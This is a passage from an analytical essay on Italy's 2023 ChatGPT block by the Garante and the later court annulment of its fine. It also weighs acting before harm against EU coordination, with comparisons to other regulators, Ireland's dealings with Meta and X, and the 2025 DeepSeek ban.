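Colla rejected this distinction, citing a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no regulator has taken a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion dealt with continuing breaches, but it describes the question as arising only "mainly" with those. Colla added that competence cannot depend on the kind of breach, because a court must know who is competent before it examines the breaches. She also noted that other national regulators had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

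In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga object that the judge never explained how Ireland could gain authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If Ireland has no such authority, nobody can punish what OpenAI did around the launch. They fear that DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators are investigating, could escape in the same way by opening an office just before a fine. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it says that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish regulator will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The two sides disagree about Ireland's powers over past conduct, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

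Italian law allows a further challenge only before the Court of Cassation, the country's highest court. ADVANT Nctm's analysis, dated 17 June 2026, mentions no such challenge and describes the Italian case as closed "for now".

The ruling has little bearing on the March order because the judge's objection depends on a change that came more than ten months later. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its sanction proceedings as late as January 2024. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognized base in the EU, so each national regulator could act on its own territory. Even where a lead authority exists, Article 66 of the GDPR lets other regulators take urgent provisional measures, an exception the judge mentioned.

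The annulment therefore does not show that the March order was unlawful. The judge did not consider whether that order had been proportionate, and the court's chronology records no challenge to it by OpenAI. But the order's defenders can no longer cite a valid decision confirming the breaches.

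## Should a regulator act before harm is shown and before other countries move?

The March order named no injured person, and no other European regulator had acted against ChatGPT when Stanzione signed it. So even someone who thought OpenAI was breaking the law could ask why Italy had to act first and so soon. Scorza partly answered this in his public explanations.

Scorza told the press that ChatGPT fell short of the GDPR in three ways, according to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023). These three failings match the March order's findings on missing information, legal basis and inaccurate answers. He also expected the Garante and OpenAI to examine the problems together and agree on a plan to fix them.

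Neither this explanation nor his later remarks on DeepSeek contains a general principle that regulators should act before harm occurs. To get from his stated reasons to an immediate stop, the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. EU data protection law binds any company that serves people in Italy, even one with no office there.
2. OpenAI was already breaking that law.
3. The breach wrongs the people whose data the company uses, even if they lose nothing else.
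4. Delay makes the wrong harder to put right.
5. The regulator should therefore stop the processing first and discuss remedies afterwards.

Scorza himself made the point about jurisdiction, though he was discussing DeepSeek. He also said plainly that OpenAI was in breach. The breaches he listed don't depend on anyone having suffered a loss, which implies that unlawful use is wrong in itself. The claim about delay came from other people and is not among his reported reasons.

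### Is unlawful data use already a harm?

The law largely supports treating the unlawful use of personal data as a harm in itself. The GDPR treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, as the Tribunale di Roma noted when it annulled the fine. A regulator doesn't have to prove damage before using its powers. When a company uses someone's data without a legal basis, that person has lost control over it, even if no other harm follows.

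A regulator's task is to end breaches of the GDPR, so it can act before anyone has suffered damage. Damage is required when people sue for compensation. In May 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must have suffered damage and that a breach alone is not enough.

However, this reasoning applies to every breach. A shop with a defective privacy notice also infringes its customers' rights, but no regulator immediately closes every such shop. The Garante could therefore open a case without waiting for a victim, but it needed a further reason to stop the processing at once.

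Protecting children was the most natural reason to act before harm was shown. If a chatbot gives a ten-year-old a disturbing answer, a later correction doesn't undo it. Clifford Chance reports that the Garante gave the missing age check a "pivotal role" in its decision. Yet Scorza's three grounds, as the firm relays them, don't include protecting children.

### Does waiting make a service impossible to correct?

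Razzante came close to this claim when he defended the order on 3 April 2023. He feared that the situation would slip out of control before the EU finished its AI rules. Agostino Ghiglia, a member of the Garante's board, made a similar argument. He noted that new AI laws would take years and said, "That's why we decided to act swiftly with ChatGPT" (Pollina and Mukherjee, *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban*). The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, called for EU and national investigations and, according to The Next Web (2023), feared that people would be exposed to a poorly regulated technology until the AI Act took effect.

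Those who warned that waiting for the AI Act would mean a long delay were right. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, more than two years after the block. But the GDPR was already in force, so the Garante could also have opened an ordinary case under it.

The ChatGPT case only partly supports the claim about delay. The Garante acted too late on training data, since the block removed nobody's name from the existing models and OpenAI could not correct their errors. But it was not too late for notices, objection forms and age checks, since a company can add a form to a popular service as easily as to an obscure one. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI introduced these measures within weeks in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

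Ireland's Data Protection Commission later provided a better example of early intervention by talking to the company first. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta had not yet trained those models on the posts, so the regulator could still prevent this. The pause lasted nearly a year. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the models' output.

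The Irish commission used court action as well as persuasion. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month.

People who wanted the Garante to talk first can fairly cite the Meta case. But Meta had its European headquarters in Ireland and long experience dealing with the commission, while OpenAI had no such relationship with the Garante. Clifford Chance described the Italian approach as "stop the processing first – investigate later" and thought it had arguably got companies to talk. Cross-Border Data Forum likewise says OpenAI made its changes because "a regulator forced the issue".

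### Why did Italy move alone?

The one-stop shop did not yet cover OpenAI, so national authorities could open their own investigations until February 2024, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains. Italy therefore did not need anyone's permission to act in March 2023, and France or Spain could have acted then on the same basis.

The Garante was more inclined to act. It had used urgent temporary measures several times in recent years, often after an incident in the news. Pollina and Mukherjee describe it as the first authority to ban Replika, to fine the facial recognition company Clearview AI and to restrict TikTok in Europe. It had 144 staff, far fewer than its counterparts in France, Spain or Britain. Ghiglia said that board members often discovered possible breaches by trying out new applications themselves. By contrast, the Spanish authority's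 first reported response was that it had received no complaint about ChatGPT, though it did not rule out an investigation.

Salvini's suggestion that the other 26 countries might be "uninterested" soon looked wrong. The table draws on Clifford Chance's collection of the first reactions and Cross-Border Data Forum's later account.

| Country | Reaction in early April 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
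| France | Asked Italy about the basis for the ban; had two complaints | An investigation and at least five complaints in all |
| Germany | Asked Italy about the basis for the ban | Investigations by several state authorities |
| Ireland | Asked Italy about the basis for the ban | Lead authority for OpenAI from February 2024 |
| Spain | No complaint received | An investigation |
| Poland | No reaction reported | An investigation after a security researcher complained of false biographical details |

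No other European regulator ordered an immediate stop, as Italy had. Outside Europe, Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April, after a complaint that OpenAI had used personal information without consent.

### The risk of 27 separate policies

In an article on Bocconi University's website, Pollicino and De Gregorio treated the Italian case as a warning that the EU's regulatory model could fragment if national authorities "go in their own directions". They wanted more coordination on AI in general and regarded the proposed AI Act as only one step towards it.

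The objection to one country acting alone is serious because the GDPR is a single law, meant to apply in the same way throughout the EU. For four weeks OpenAI blocked users in Turin but not in Lyon, although the same articles protected both. If 27 authorities each act alone, a company could be ordered to stop in one country, given a deadline in another and left alone in a third for the same product.

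The Italian order had some unifying effects. It led the EDPB to announce a task force on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023 (Orlando and Imbruglia, 2023, legal bulletin in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*). OpenAI also offered its new objection form to people throughout Europe, so the national measure improved the service outside Italy too. A critic could still object that one country's regulator had in effect negotiated for everyone else.

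The task force brought together all the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) presented its findings 13 months after the task force was created. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* calls the report the EDPB's first official statement on how the GDPR applies to AI, but the report offered only "preliminary views" because the national investigations were still open. It also gave the authorities a common list of questions.

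The task force considered OpenAI's warnings to users helpful for avoiding misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This lends some support to the Garante's March 2023 complaint about false answers, although the authority did not include that complaint among the breaches for which it later fined OpenAI.

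The joint effort did not lead to joint enforcement. By March 2026, no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country had said on a call that that country's decision was ready and would be published imminently. A footnote in the task force's report acknowledged that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing breaches to Ireland, which may have stalled several of those cases.

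A regulator that waited for a European consensus on ChatGPT would have waited a long time and might never have acted. That is a good reason for Italy not to have made its decision depend on the other 26 EU countries, but it doesn't explain why the French, German and Irish authorities had to ask afterwards what the ban was based on. Consulting them first would probably have delayed the Garante by a few days, and would have partly answered the objection about fragmentation without giving anyone a veto.

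European authorities have since achieved more together on rules than on enforcement. The dispute with Meta led the Irish commission to request an EDPB opinion on AI models. The opinion, adopted in December 2024, gave the authorities their first common framework for judging how companies train and deploy these models.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante again used its own powers to stop a foreign chatbot, DeepSeek, but it questioned the companies first and acted only after they denied its jurisdiction. Asking first did not delay it much, since the companies replied within two days, on the most natural reading of Scorza's Italian.

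Scorza's remarks to Italpress also show that, for him, jurisdiction depended on whether a company was serving people in Italy. He said the Garante would take a step back if it were true that DeepSeek was not operating in Italy and did not intend to, but he thought the companies were still providing the service.

The principle is therefore the same as in 2023, but the procedure changed. The Garante decided to send DeepSeek questions before it knew how the company would respond, so differences between the two companies do not explain the change. Scorza said in 2025 that DeepSeek's refusal had left no alternative. By that reasoning, the case for an immediate stop had been weaker against OpenAI, which had not refused anything.

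He did not draw that conclusion. He could hope that stops would not become "a standard procedure" and still think the 2023 order was justified. He also did not say that criticism of that order had led the Garante to ask DeepSeek first.

The Garante questioned DeepSeek before blocking it, but DeepSeek still did not cooperate. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the ban as still in force in March 2026 and the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is hard to reconcile with Scorza's remark that the companies were still providing the service and with Legge Zero's report that DeepSeek did not comply. OpenAI, which received no questions in advance, changed its product in four weeks. Its wish to keep its Italian users probably mattered more than whether the Garante asked questions first.

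### Scorza's later statements

In 2025 Scorza discussed the actions against OpenAI and DeepSeek on a legal podcast. The summary on his website lists them alongside "Italy's pioneering role in AI regulation" and the balance between innovation and fundamental rights, which doesn't suggest that he regrets them. The site describes his 2025 book on chatbots as a history of the programs, from Eliza in the 1960s to current models, and their effect on people's lives, rather than as a defense of the 2023 order.

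Scorza's resignation statement of January 2026 does not mention ChatGPT or OpenAI. When he wrote in it that "doing better and more is always possible", he was talking about the Garante's institutional crisis and his own part in it, not the March 2023 order. He also thanked his colleagues at the EDPB and in other international bodies, and said that defending privacy in a global society would be "simply impossible" without them.

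Scorza left the board two months before the Rome court annulled the fine. He did not withdraw his defense of the order in any of these statements, or respond to the criticism that the Garante should have questioned OpenAI first.
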